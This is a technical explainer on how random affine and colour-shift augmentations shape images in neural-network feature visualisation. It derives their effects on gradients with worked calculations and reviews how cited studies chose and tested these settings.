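# Random affine and colour-shift augmentations in feature visualisation, and how to test whether findings about a model survive the change

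## Why images are transformed during activation maximisation

Researchers use feature visualisation to study what a neural network that processes images has learned. The usual procedure is activation maximisation, which Erhan and colleagues introduced in 2009. A researcher chooses one part of the network, called a unit, runs an optimisation to build an image that activates it as strongly as possible, and treats the image as evidence of what the unit responds to. A unit may be a single neuron, a channel (one filter, repeated at every position in the image) or a direction in the network's activations that another method has identified. When the target is a class label or a written prompt instead of an internal unit, the same procedure is called inversion.

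A simpler alternative is to search a collection of photographs for the ones that activate the unit most. But things often appear together in photographs, so a unit for grass and a unit for cows could share most of their top photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) argued in *Feature Visualization* that optimisation separates the causes of an activation from things that merely correlate with them.

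### From noise to an image

In ordinary training the images stay fixed and the network's weights change. Here the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. Write $x$ for the image and $f(x)$ for the score to be raised. The computer fills $x$ with random noise, runs it through the model and reads off $f(x)$. It then computes the gradient $\nabla_x f(x)$, which holds one number for each pixel and colour channel: the rate at which the score would rise if that value went up a little. Then it moves the whole image a small step uphill,

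$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \nabla_x f(x),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and starts again from the new image. Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps per image. Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, ran 3,400, enlarging the image on the way from 64 pixels a side to 128 and then 224.

For an internal unit, $f$ is the activation, either at one position or summed over all positions. For a class, $f$ is usually the logit, the raw evidence for that class before the model converts its scores into probabilities. Olah and colleagues got better-looking images from logits than from probabilities. The standard explanation is that a probability can also rise because the evidence for every other class falls.

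CLIP needs a different score. It is a family of models, first released by OpenAI in 2021, that match images with captions. Each model has two networks: an image encoder $V$ turns an image into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a text encoder $T$ does the same for a piece of text. Training raises the similarity between an image and its own caption and lowers its similarity to the other captions in the same batch. The measure is cosine similarity,

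$$\cos\big(V(x), T(p)\big) = \frac{V(x)\cdot T(p)}{\lVert V(x)\rVert \, \lVert T(p)\rVert},$$

which equals 1 when the two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. To invert CLIP for a prompt $p$, one takes this similarity as $f(x)$ and climbs. No fixed list of classes limits the target, so "a peaceful sunset" and "a worried person" are both possible prompts.

### Why the plain method gives noise

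The method as described raises the score but produces a useless picture. The image fills with high-frequency patterns, in which brightness and colour change sharply from one pixel to the next. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, report that an image's CLIP embedding can match the target almost perfectly while a person sees only noise. Such images are closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misjudge them.

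Images are transformed partly because a great many of them share nearly the same embedding, and nothing in the objective favours the recognisable ones. A colour image 224 pixels square holds 150,528 numbers, while the CLIP embedding that Fort and Whitaker used holds 512.

The gradient itself adds a bias towards fine patterns. Convolutional networks shrink the image as they process it, often with strided convolutions, in which a filter moves across the image more than one pixel at a time. If a filter three pixels wide moves in steps of two, its windows along one row cover pixels 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 7. Pixel 3 falls in two windows and pixel 2 in only one, so pixel 3 receives gradient from twice as many windows on the backward pass. The imbalance is larger in two dimensions, where some pixels receive gradient from four windows while a neighbour receives it from one. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah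 (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, traced checkerboard patterns to this uneven overlap, which occurs whenever the stride does not divide the filter's width.

Max-pooling has a related effect. It keeps only the largest value in each small window, so during backpropagation the gradient reaches only the position that held that value. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in ResNet50, a standard convolutional network. The gradient's high-frequency content rose sharply at each max-pooling step and fell when they substituted average pooling. It followed much the same profile in a network with random, untrained weights, so the pattern is not evidence of what a trained network has learned.

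Architecture explains only part of the noise. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, have no max-pooling, and Muzellec and colleagues found that filtering their gradients helped less. Yet Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found far more high-frequency energy in a vision transformer's visualisations than in natural photographs. Training also matters. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), inverting ordinary CLIP models produces mainly noise, while inverting CLIP models trained further against adversarial examples produces clearly recognisable features of the prompt. Some of the noise therefore probably reflects what the trained model is sensitive to, so removing all of it would also remove some information about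 the model. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that they did not fully understand why the patterns form.

### The spectrum of regularisation

Regularisation is any constraint that steers the optimisation away from noise. Olah and colleagues arrange the options on a spectrum from weak to strong. The weakest option is no constraint, which produces an adversarial example. Next come penalties on high frequencies, then random transforms of the image, then learned priors. At the strong end, the researcher picks real photographs from a dataset instead of optimising an image.

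The commonest frequency penalty is total variation (TV), which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. For an image of height $H$ and width $W$, one simple version is

$$\mathrm{TV}(x) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\lvert x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j}\rvert + \lvert x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j}\rvert\Big).$$

A uniform grey image scores 0. A checkerboard of single black (0) and white (1) pixels scores almost 2. An image 224 pixels wide that is black on the left and white on the right scores 1/224, or about 0.004, because only one column of differences counts. The penalty therefore hits pixel noise hundreds of times harder than a clean edge. It hits fur and gravel hard as well, since it has no means of telling a real texture from an artefact. The weight on the penalty is hard to set. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *Plug-In Inversion*, found that low weights left noise and high weights gave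 blur, unless they also applied ColorShift, a random change to each colour channel. (Anyone reimplementing these methods should check the sign: Kazemi and colleagues print TV with a plus inside a maximisation, where it has to enter with a minus to act as a penalty.)

A learned prior is much stronger. Typically, a generator network trained on photographs produces the image, and the optimisation searches only among the network's outputs. The images look realistic, but Olah and colleagues warn that it may be unclear what came from the model under study and what came from the prior. If the image for a dog unit includes a collar, the unit may respond to collars, or the generator may have learned that dogs wear them. Fel and colleagues go further and say the two contributions are impossible to disentangle.

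### Optimising an average over transforms

Random transforms look like a lighter touch, because they involve no model of what photographs look like. An augmentation is a random transform $A$ of the image before each pass through the model. The recipe of Olah and colleagues, for example, shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5 per cent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again. The objective becomes an expectation, the average score over all the transforms that the recipe can draw:

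$$\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{A\sim\mathcal{A}}\big[f(A(x))\big].$$

The optimiser samples a new random transform at each step instead of computing this average exactly. It applies the transform to a copy of the image $x$, scores the copy, and backpropagates the gradient through the transform to update $x$. The transform is applied only to the copy. Over hundreds of steps, the updates approximate gradient ascent on the average.

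Randomly shifting the image reduces noise because a checkerboard that lines up with the network's grid at one offset misses it at the next, so its contributions partly cancel. An eye is still recognisable as an eye after a shift of two pixels. Odena and colleagues found that DeepDream, an early visualisation method, produced severe artefacts when the network stayed at a fixed position, and that changing the position at every step reduced them.

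A single draw gives an erratic gradient. Ensembling averages the objective over $b$ differently augmented copies of the same image at each step,

$$\frac{1}{b}\sum_{k=1}^{b} f(A_k(x)),$$

which cuts the variance of the gradient estimate by a factor of $b$ when the draws are independent. *VQGAN-CLIP* (2022), a text-to-image method that uses CLIP as its guide, averages over many copies for this reason. Ghiasi and colleagues used up to 32 copies with ColorShift, though one or two already gave satisfactory images. There is a practical trap here. Kazemi and colleagues chose the Kornia software library because PyTorch's default augmentations apply the same random transform to every image in a batch. With $b$ copies of one image, that would mean computing the same thing $b$ times.

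Augmentation is seldom enough on its own. When Fort and Whitaker added augmentations and an average over several CLIP models to plain pixel optimisation, some structure appeared but the image still lacked coherence. The image looked natural only once they also built it as a sum of layers at many resolutions. Other recent methods also combine techniques. *SALVE* (2025), for example, uses random transforms, a total variation penalty and a penalty on large pixel values.

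### What the experimenter puts into the image

Plain activation maximisation searches for the image that activates a unit most. The augmented version searches for an image that activates the unit strongly on average across random shifts, rotations and colour changes, so the result partly reflects the experimenter's choice of transforms. Kazemi and colleagues defend this by arguing that a picture of a bird is still a picture of a bird after the transform, so a genuine match should still activate the unit.

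That argument is convincing for birds, but less so for a unit that depends on the property the transform varies. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, visualised features of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Every image for one feature showed strokes running from top left to bottom right. The photographs and paintings that activated it most shared that diagonal, but no object or texture. They rotated the images by 5 degrees during visualisation, which barely changes a diagonal. Rotating through all angles would have averaged out the diagonal that defines the feature.

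In the same study, stronger transforms and an additional penalty turned a muddy texture into a clean, cable-like structure, changing what the feature seemed to be. Szokalski and Modrzejewski suggest that these constraints helped the optimiser escape a poor local maximum, and the dataset examples support this because they also show cable-like structures. But they attribute the change to the transforms and the penalty together, so the transforms alone may not explain it. They also updated their settings only when the result looked better. Choosing settings this way tends to produce clear images, perhaps even for units that respond to a mix of things.

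Constraints may sometimes be too restrictive and hide content that the model does represent. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) suspect this of the random shifts, noise and multi-resolution layers they used together in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*. A transform that suits one model also may not suit another. *If you can describe it, they can see it* (2024) switched off random affine transforms (combinations of rotation, shift and scaling) when moving from CLIP to ViLT, a different vision-language model, because the transforms produced noisy images with ViLT.

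### A recognisable image and a true finding

A recognisable image can still suggest something false about the model. One example is a unit in GoogLeNet, the network that Olah and colleagues studied. Simple optimisation gave an image with two eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggests that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. They then optimised several images at once, with a term that pushed the images to differ. Some of these had no eyes, and one had edges curving upwards. The photographs that activated the unit included one of a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur. The unit actually responds mostly to fur texture.

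An image can activate a channel strongly without being interpretable. In the Stable Diffusion study, a jumble of eyes, paws and feathers drove one raw channel to an activation of 14.3, compared with 3 to 5 in normal operation. Szokalski and Modrzejewski note that the field still has no accepted metric for human interpretability, so they judged their images by looking at them.

A claim about the model needs evidence other than the image. In *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) paired each visualisation with the photographs that most activated the same feature. One visualisation suggested gravel, and the top photograph showed a lizard on a gravel road. The feature was active on the gravel but not on the lizard. Wybitul and colleagues instead showed their images to a separate model, GPT-5. Given the hint that the image showed an animal, GPT-5 recognised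 about half of the animals synthesised from the first layer of the model under study. Wybitul and colleagues claimed that a model's representations of a word and of a picture share content, so recognition is itself evidence for their claim. For a claim that a model associates a profession with one gender, recognition shows only what the picture depicts. Kazemi and colleagues made such claims about CLIP, using random affine transforms and colour jitter where earlier work had relied mainly on ColorShift. They did not report whether the same associations appear when ColorShift is restored.

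## What random affine transforms do to the image

Augmentation in feature visualisation began with small random shifts, and most recipes now add rotation and scaling. All three are affine transforms, which keep straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel. Their geometry is simple, so we can work out much of their effect on the image with a short calculation.

### Moving pixels with a matrix

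Measure positions in pixels from the centre of the image, with $u$ running to the right and $v$ running down. A transform that scales by $s$, rotates by $\theta$ and shifts by $(t_u, t_v)$ sends the point $(u,v)$ to $(u',v')$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}u'\\v'\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}s\cos\theta & -s\sin\theta & t_u\\ s\sin\theta & s\cos\theta & t_v\\ 0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}u\\v\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

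The extra 1 lets one matrix include the shift, so a chain of transforms becomes a product of matrices. With $s=1$ and $\theta=0$, only the shift remains, and drawing that shift at random gives translation jitter. Some recipes also include shear, which slants the image so that squares become parallelograms.

The order of the transforms matters. Shifting a picture 16 pixels to the right and then rotating the frame 90 degrees clockwise puts the picture's centre 16 pixels below the middle, whereas rotating first puts it 16 pixels to the right. Enlarging a random crop to the full input size is also an affine transform. If the crop is half as wide as the image, enlarging it doubles the size of everything inside, so $s=2$, and the crop's position determines the shift.

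A transformed pixel rarely lands exactly on another pixel, so software works backwards. For each output pixel, it applies the inverse matrix to find the source point, then estimates the colour there from the surrounding pixels. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the nearest four. For a source point at (10.3, 20.6), the weights are 0.28, 0.12, 0.42 and 0.18. On the backward pass, the gradient at the output pixel flows to the same four pixels in the same proportions. This averaging itself smooths the image. For example, a horizontal shift of exactly half a pixel averages neighbours in pairs, which turns a row of alternating black and white pixels into uniform grey. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest pixel instead. It avoids the blur, but when it shrinks an image it skips some pixels, and those receive no gradient in that step.

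Shifting or rotating an image also leaves part of the frame empty. One remedy is to pad the image, as *SALVE* does with a 16-pixel border of the constant value 0.5 before applying its transforms and cropping the centre back to 224 pixels a side. Another is to optimise a canvas larger than the network's input and pass a random window of it to the network at each step. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) used a canvas 272 pixels wide with a network whose input is 227 pixels wide, so the window has 46 possible positions in each direction. Pixels near the middle of the canvas lie inside every possible window, but a corner pixel lies inside only one of the 2,116, so the optimiser hardly ever updates it.

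### What the averaging removes

The effect on the gradient is easiest to derive for a linear unit, which multiplies every pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Write $w$ for the list of weights, the unit's template, so that $f(x)=w^{\top}x$. A shift, rotation or scaling mixes pixel values in fixed proportions, so it acts on the image as a large matrix $A$. (A constant border colour adds a number that does not depend on $x$ and so leaves the gradient alone.) The score of the transformed copy is $w^{\top}Ax$, and its gradient with respect to $x$ is $A^{\top}w$. The average over random transforms is

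$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}[f(Ax)]=\mathbb{E}[A^{\top}w].$$

$A^{\top}w$ is the template transformed by the inverse of $A$, apart from interpolation effects and a change of strength under scaling. The optimiser therefore pushes the image towards the average of these transformed templates over all the transforms used. The copies reinforce each other where they agree and cancel where positive weights overlap negative ones.

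Consider a single row of pixels and a template that is a wave, $w(u)=\cos(2\pi u/\lambda)$, with wavelength $\lambda$. Let the shift take every whole number from $-T$ to $T$ with equal probability. The average is the same wave multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{2T+1}\sum_{k=-T}^{T}\cos\frac{2\pi k}{\lambda}=\frac{\sin\big((2T+1)\pi/\lambda\big)}{(2T+1)\,\sin(\pi/\lambda)}.$$

With $T=4$ there are nine shifts. A pattern that alternates every pixel (a wavelength of 2 pixels) keeps its sign under five of them and reverses it under four, so averaging over the shifts leaves one ninth of its strength, or 11 per cent. A wave 32 pixels long keeps about 88 per cent. The same formula gives the other values below, where a minus sign means that light and dark have swapped.

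| Wavelength in pixels | Strength left by shifts of −4 to +4 | Strength left by shifts of −16 to +16 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 3% |
| 8 | −11% | 3% |
| 16 | 56% | 3% |
| 32 | 88% | −3% |
| 64 | 97% | 62% |
| 128 | 99% | 89% |

In two dimensions, the horizontal and vertical factors multiply. With shifts of up to 4 pixels each way, a one-pixel checkerboard keeps 1/81 of its strength, about 1 per cent. Vertical stripes one pixel wide keep 1/9, because vertical shifts don't change them.

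These figures are averages over many steps. The pattern enters the gradient at full strength in every step and cancels only as the steps accumulate. For the alternating pattern and steps of equal size, the running average after $n$ steps has a mean of 11 per cent and a standard deviation of roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 10 percentage points after 100 steps and 2 after the 2,560 that Olah and colleagues ran. A short optimisation can therefore keep noise that a longer one with the same transforms would remove.

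### Rotation and scaling act unevenly

Jitter moves every point by the same amount. Rotation by an angle $\theta$ moves a point at distance $r$ from the centre by

$$d=2r\sin(\theta/2).$$

A 30-degree rotation moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by about 52 pixels and the corner of a 224-pixel image by 82, but leaves the centre in place. Even a 5-degree rotation moves the point 100 pixels out by 9. Rotation alone therefore smooths the outer parts of the image heavily and leaves noise in the middle almost untouched.

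The direction of movement also affects which patterns blur. Rotation moves points around circles, so it blurs a pattern of spokes but leaves concentric rings intact. Scaling by a factor $s$ moves a point at distance $r$ from the centre inwards or outwards by $|s-1|\,r$, so it blurs the rings but leaves the spokes intact. Enlarging the image by 5 per cent moves a point that is 20 pixels from the centre outwards by one pixel, which is enough to reverse a pattern that alternates every pixel.

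Combining rotation and scaling with jitter evens this out. Olah and colleagues shift the image both before and after rotating it. The first shift brings a different part of the image to the pivot at each step, and the second changes how the rotated image lines up with the network's grid.

### Why the images stay sharp

On the linear calculation, shifts of up to 16 pixels should erase nearly all detail finer than 32 pixels. Yet recipes with shifts of that size produce clear eyes and fur. The calculation breaks down because a deep network has no fixed template. Its gradient depends on the image it receives, so the average becomes

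$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}[f(Ax)]=\mathbb{E}\big[A^{\top}\nabla f(Ax)\big],$$

where $\nabla f(Ax)$ changes with every transform.

If a unit responds identically under every transform in the recipe, then $f(Ax)=f(x)$ for every image $x$. Differentiating both sides gives $A^{\top}\nabla f(Ax)=\nabla f(x)$, so each transformed copy yields the ordinary gradient, and averaging these gradients changes nothing. Augmentation removes patterns whose effect on the unit depends on their exact placement, but leaves other patterns, however fine they are.

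Convolutional networks nearly meet this condition for shifts when the objective sums a channel over all positions. An edge that moves a few pixels to the right activates the same filter at a neighbouring position, so the sum hardly changes. Artefacts tied to the network's grid do not meet the condition, so jitter suppresses them but not the edge. When the objective is a single neuron at a fixed position, it leaves out activations at neighbouring positions, so the linear calculation is a better guide.

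By the same reasoning, random shifts (jitter) will not remove a meaningless fine texture if the network responds to that texture wherever it appears.

### From jitter to a standard recipe

Jitter came out of Google's 2015 "inceptionism" work, which also produced DeepDream. In *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi formally defined it as an expectation over uniform random shifts, with a new shift at every step. They argued that jitter counterbalances the heavy downsampling in a network's early layers by interpolating between pixels on the backward pass. In their example, jitter produced larger and crisper structures in the image for the "tree frog" output neuron of AlexNet, an early image classifier.

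Mahendran and Vedaldi also tied the range of the shift to the stride of the layer under study, which is the distance in input pixels between neighbouring positions in that layer. They set $T$ to a quarter of the stride and drew shifts from 0 to $T-1$. In AlexNet's final layers the stride is 32, so the image moves by up to 7 pixels. In the third convolutional layer the stride is 16, so it moves by up to 3. In the first layer the stride is 4, so $T$ is 1 and the image does not move.

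Nguyen and colleagues found a more limited benefit the same year. Jitter often produced crisp, high-resolution images, but the colours remained unnatural and recognisable fragments repeated without forming a whole. An image for "ostrich", for example, might contain several heads and no bodies. Judging by eye, as in the tree frog comparison, they also found total variation alone as good as total variation with jitter. Their smoothing was unusually thorough, running 100 iterations of a separate procedure after every gradient step, so there may have been little noise left for jitter to remove.

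Nguyen and colleagues got far fewer repeated fragments when they kept the centre of each window within a small square in the middle of the canvas. They did this as part of a five-phase schedule that went from a blurred image to a sharp one. The schedule also changed the amount of smoothing and the learning rate, so window position may not be the only cause.

Later recipes added the other affine transforms. Lucid, a software library that can reproduce results from *Feature Visualization*, has a short example for one GoogLeNet channel on an image 64 pixels wide. The code pads the image by 2 pixels, jitters it by 1 pixel, rescales it by one of 21 factors between 0.91 and 1.10, and then rotates it by a whole number of degrees from −5 to 5. Even a one-pixel shift helps against the finest noise, because shifts of −1, 0 and 1 cut an alternating pattern to a third of its strength, by the formula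 above.

Transforms of this kind were still the default in 2025, largely through Lucent, the PyTorch counterpart to Lucid. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) kept Lucent's default rotation, scaling and cropping when they visualised directions in ResNet50. They had found each direction by training a simple classifier to recognise a concept, such as "car", from the network's activations. The image for "car" also showed vegetation and roads, which suggested that the classifier had partly learned the surroundings of cars. The photographs that best matched the direction showed roads and vegetation too, so this conclusion does not rest on the default transforms alone. *SALVE* uses a similar sequence of padding, jitter of 8 pixels, scaling, rotation and a central crop.

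### What the transforms cost

A wide jitter can lower the activation that the optimisation is supposed to raise. Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, found this while looking for channels that respond to the same feature at different sizes. Each block of ResNet18 adds its input to its output. Longon optimised images for a channel's centre neuron before and after that addition, and compared the activations they caused. The comparison requires accurate activation values, but images optimised with high jitter did not reliably activate the centre neuron.

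The likely reason is that a neuron in an early layer responds only to a small patch of the image. In AlexNet's first layer the patch is 11 pixels wide, so a shift of 16 pixels moves a pattern completely out of it. Longon dropped jitter for two early blocks, reduced it to 4 pixels for one later block and part of another, and kept the default of 16 elsewhere. This reduced interpretability somewhat but made the activations more accurate.

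That choice complicates comparisons between blocks. About 9 and 1.5 per cent of channels passed the test for scale invariance in the two blocks without jitter, while about 18 per cent passed in each of two deeper blocks. Depth and jitter changed together, so jitter might account for part of the difference. Longon found separate evidence that the selected channels matter in the deeper pair. Disabling them harmed recognition of enlarged images slightly more than expected from disabling random channels.

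Rotation, translation and resizing can also leave artefacts at the edges of the image. Eitel, Melkonyan and Ritter (2022), in *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data*, found this for all three when they compared transforms on one channel of a network trained to detect artificial square lesions in brain scans. These artefacts are a particular problem for a unit that responds to straight edges, because the border of a rotated image is itself a straight edge. In the same comparison, bilinear interpolation kept more contrast than bicubic interpolation, which uses a larger neighbourhood of pixels, and kept finer grain than nearest-neighbour interpolation.

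Eitel and colleagues applied these transforms only every 50th step out of 256, about five times per image. Five draws are too few for the averaging derived above, so their results are weak evidence about recipes that draw a new transform at every step. They also use "jitter" differently, to mean a random change of brightness.

Random crops can change what the image appears to contain. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a method that starts from a photograph instead of noise and exaggerates whatever in it a unit responds to. At each step it averages the objective over 16 random transforms that combine crops with added noise. Smaller crops gave the image more definition, but when every crop was small, tiny hallucinated objects appeared. Drawing crops of all sizes at each step gave a balanced result.

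If a crop a quarter of the image's width fills the network's whole input, everything in it becomes four times as wide and tall. Each image pixel then covers about 16 input pixels and receives their combined gradient, so pixel-level noise in the gradient tends to cancel. But the optimiser can also draw small copies of an object in many places, because the crop enlarges each one to a size that suits the unit. Larger crops probably counteract this because they also reward structure that extends across the image.

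### What becomes unreadable, and how to choose the range

An image optimised under strong affine transforms is poor evidence about any property that the transforms vary. Take orientation. Suppose that a unit's response to a bar changes with the angle $\phi$ from its preferred direction as $\cos 2\phi$. Uniform random rotation between $-\Theta$ and $\Theta$ leaves a fraction

$$\frac{\sin 2\Theta}{2\Theta}$$

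of that preference, with $\Theta$ in radians. At 5 degrees more than 99 per cent remains, at 30 degrees 83 per cent, and at 90 degrees nothing. The diagonal strokes in Stable Diffusion therefore survive the usual 5 degrees but would vanish under full rotation.

Exact position can also carry information, even in a convolutional network. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that the directions for some concepts, such as "building", often relied on a feature in the upper corners of the image, possibly as a sign of open sky. They suspect that padding inside the network lets it encode absolute position. They found the effect using heat maps over photographs, and say that other visualisation methods do not easily detect it. Random shifts and crops would tend to hide the effect, since they change what lies in the corner at every step.

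The scaling range has to be narrow compared with the size difference being studied. Longon tested whether doubling a pattern's size changed a channel's response, and scaling by about 5 per cent is small compared with a factor of two. If the recipe instead draws crops from a tenth of the image's width up to the full width, the size of an object in the finished image is weak evidence of the size the unit prefers.

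A sensible range is wide enough to break up pixel noise but narrow enough to preserve the detail in question. As a rough guide, the formula for shifts implies that a pattern keeps about 90 per cent of its strength if the number of possible positions is at most a quarter of its wavelength. For detail that repeats every 32 pixels, the limit is about eight positions. This limit is more realistic for a single neuron and cautious for a channel summed over all positions, where detail survives larger shifts. Mahendran and Vedaldi's rule also uses the layer's stride, which leads to little or no jitter in the earliest layers.

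The best measure of a rotation is how far it moves the outer parts of the image. Even a 5-degree range displaces detail near the corners of a 224-pixel image by 14 pixels. The effect of a shift given in pixels also depends on resolution. A 16-pixel shift is a quarter of the width of a 64-pixel image, but a fourteenth of the width of a 224-pixel one. If a recipe enlarges the image in stages and keeps the shift fixed in pixels, it therefore disturbs the early, coarse stages most, and those stages determine the overall layout.

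It also helps to measure the finished image's activation with every transform switched off. If the activation is low compared with a run that used less jitter, that suggests the range is too wide for that unit. When reconstructing photographs from a network's activations, Mahendran and Vedaldi ran 300 steps with jitter, then 50 without it at a tenth of the learning rate. The extra steps slightly reduced the reconstruction error without changing the images qualitatively. They did not use these steps for activation maximisation, but similar ones might recover some of the activation lost to jitter.

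## What colour-shift transforms do to the image

Unlike random affine transforms, which move pixels and leave their colours almost unchanged, ColorShift keeps pixels in place and changes the image's colours at random, often to values that no photograph contains. Ghiasi and colleagues, who believed ColorShift was new to model inversion, showed in 2022 that it helped produce recognisable images in their tests, but they could only conjecture why.

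### One pixel through ColorShift

A colour image has a red, a green and a blue channel. For each channel $c$, the software draws a factor $\sigma_c$ and an offset $\mu_c$, then applies them to every pixel in that channel:

$$\mathrm{ColorShift}(x)_c=\sigma_c x_c-\mu_c,\qquad \mu_c\sim U(-1,1),\quad \sigma_c=e^{s_c},\quad s_c\sim U(-1,1).$$

Here $U(-1,1)$ means that every value between −1 and 1 is equally likely. The factor $\sigma$ therefore runs from $e^{-1}\approx 0.37$ to $e\approx 2.72$. Its median is 1, but its mean is a little higher, because doubling a number adds more than halving it takes away:

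$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma]=\frac{e-e^{-1}}{2}\approx 1.18.$$

Some versions add $\mu$ instead of subtracting it. This makes no difference, since the range of $\mu$ is symmetric around zero.

Take an orange pixel, with values on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), and one possible draw:

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pixel | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Factor σ | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Offset μ | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
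| Shifted pixel | 0.10 | 1.40 | −0.36 |

A screen would clip these values and show bright green. Without clipping, the network receives a green value above 1 and a blue value below 0. A mid-grey pixel, with 0.5 in every channel, leaves the 0 to 1 range in at least one channel in about 88 per cent of draws.

Shapes survive because all the pixels in a channel share the same factor and offset. If the pixel next to the orange one has a red value of 0.70, its shifted value is 0.05. The offset cancels when the two pixels are compared, so the factor alone reduces their difference in red from 0.10 to 0.05. The pixel with more red still has more, since $\sigma$ is always positive. Overall brightness is less stable. At a boundary where red rises and green falls, the side that looks brighter can depend on which channel has the larger factor.

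Anyone reimplementing ColorShift needs to know whether it comes before or after input normalisation, because the same formula can produce offsets that differ about fourfold in size. Most networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, expect each colour channel to have its average subtracted and the result divided by its standard deviation. For red, these numbers are usually 0.485 and 0.229. An offset of 1 in the red channel therefore equals the whole range from dark to bright if ColorShift comes before normalisation, but only 0.229 of that range if it comes after. Applying ColorShift after normalisation also means that its factor stretches colours away from the average instead of away from black.

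### Colour jitter stays closer to natural colours

Colour jitter is a milder transform that researchers often use when training image networks. *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2021) describes it as a random change to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Kazemi and colleagues set the strength to 0.4 for the first three and 0.1 for hue when they inverted CLIP. In the usual implementation, a strength of 0.4 multiplies each property by a random factor between 0.6 and 1.4. A hue strength of 0.1 shifts the hue by up to a tenth of the colour circle, or 36 degrees, in either direction.

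A brightness factor of 1.2 turns the orange pixel into (0.96, 0.60, 0.24), a brighter orange. The pixel's hue is 30 degrees on the colour circle, where red is 0 and yellow is 60. The hue change can therefore shift it as far as red or yellow, but not to green or blue.

ColorShift can change the hue much further because it draws a separate factor and offset for each channel. One draw can multiply red by 2.72 and green by 0.37, a ratio of more than seven, and the next can swap those factors.

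The usual justification for colour jitter is that it leaves most of an image's high-level content intact. *VQGAN-CLIP* gives this reason for a set of transforms that includes it. The same is harder to argue for ColorShift, which may produce colours unlike anything in the model's training data.

### Averaging over colours smooths nothing

For a linear unit, random shifts blur the gradient, but ColorShift does not. Write $w_c$ for the unit's weights in channel $c$. After ColorShift, its score is

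$$f(\mathrm{ColorShift}(x))=\sum_c\Big(\sigma_c\,w_c^{\top}x_c-\mu_c\sum_i w_{c,i}\Big).$$

The second term does not contain $x$, so the offset has no effect on the gradient. The gradient in channel $c$ is $\sigma_c w_c$. The mean of $\sigma_c$ is 1.18 in all three channels, so the expected gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by 1.18.

Making the gradient larger without changing its direction removes no noise. Random shifts of up to 4 pixels cut a one-pixel checkerboard to about 1 per cent of its strength, but ColorShift leaves it at full strength. The factor of 1.18 also has little effect with Adam, the optimiser many of these recipes use, because Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradient.

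Within one channel, the gradient's strength varies between draws with a standard deviation of 56 per cent of its mean. Averaging over 32 independently shifted copies reduces this to 10 per cent, and averaging over 64 reduces it to 7 per cent. Ensembling therefore makes the colours steadier during optimisation, but it doesn't smooth the image for a linear unit.

For a real network, the expected gradient is

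$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}[f(\sigma x-\mu)]=\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma\,\nabla f(\sigma x-\mu)\big],$$

with a separate $\sigma$ and $\mu$ for each channel. ColorShift can change the direction of this average only if $\nabla f$ itself depends on the colours that reach the network. Any benefit beyond a rescaled gradient must therefore come from the network's nonlinearity.

### A rectified unit with two pixels

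The simplest common nonlinearity is the rectifier, $\max(0,z)$, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Imagine a unit that receives only two pixels from one channel, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and responds when the first is brighter:

$$\max(0,\;x_1-x_2).$$

If a ReLU unit has weights 1 and −1 on pixels $x_1$ and $x_2$, ColorShift's offset cancels because the weights sum to zero, and the unit's response is $\sigma\max(0,x_1-x_2)$. If the pixels are 0.6 and 0.4, the response varies between 0.07 and 0.54 as $\sigma$ varies, but never falls to zero.

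Now suppose that the unit responds to the average colour of the two pixels, $m=(x_1+x_2)/2$. Its weights are one half each and sum to 1, so the offset remains:

$$\max(0,\;\sigma m-\mu).$$

With the same pixels, $m$ is 0.5. A draw of $\sigma=1$ and $\mu=0.8$ gives −0.3 before the rectifier and zero after it, so the unit is off and contributes no gradient in that step. The unit is off in about 22 per cent of draws, and it is still off in 9 per cent when both pixels are at full brightness. It would stay on in every draw only if the average exceeded 2.72, which no displayable colour can reach.

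The example gives some support to Ghiasi and colleagues' conjecture that random colours push the optimiser to put information into structure instead of colour. An edge activates the edge unit more dependably than a colour activates the colour unit, because the colour signal is intermittent.

But the same example shows that the push can be weak. When $m$ is 0.5, a small increase in the average colour raises the colour unit's expected response by 1.01 times that increase. The corresponding figure for the edge unit is 1.18. The optimiser still gains from increasing the average colour, and if the recipe does not limit pixel values, it can make the colour unit respond more reliably by using more extreme colours. That could help make some inverted images look garish.

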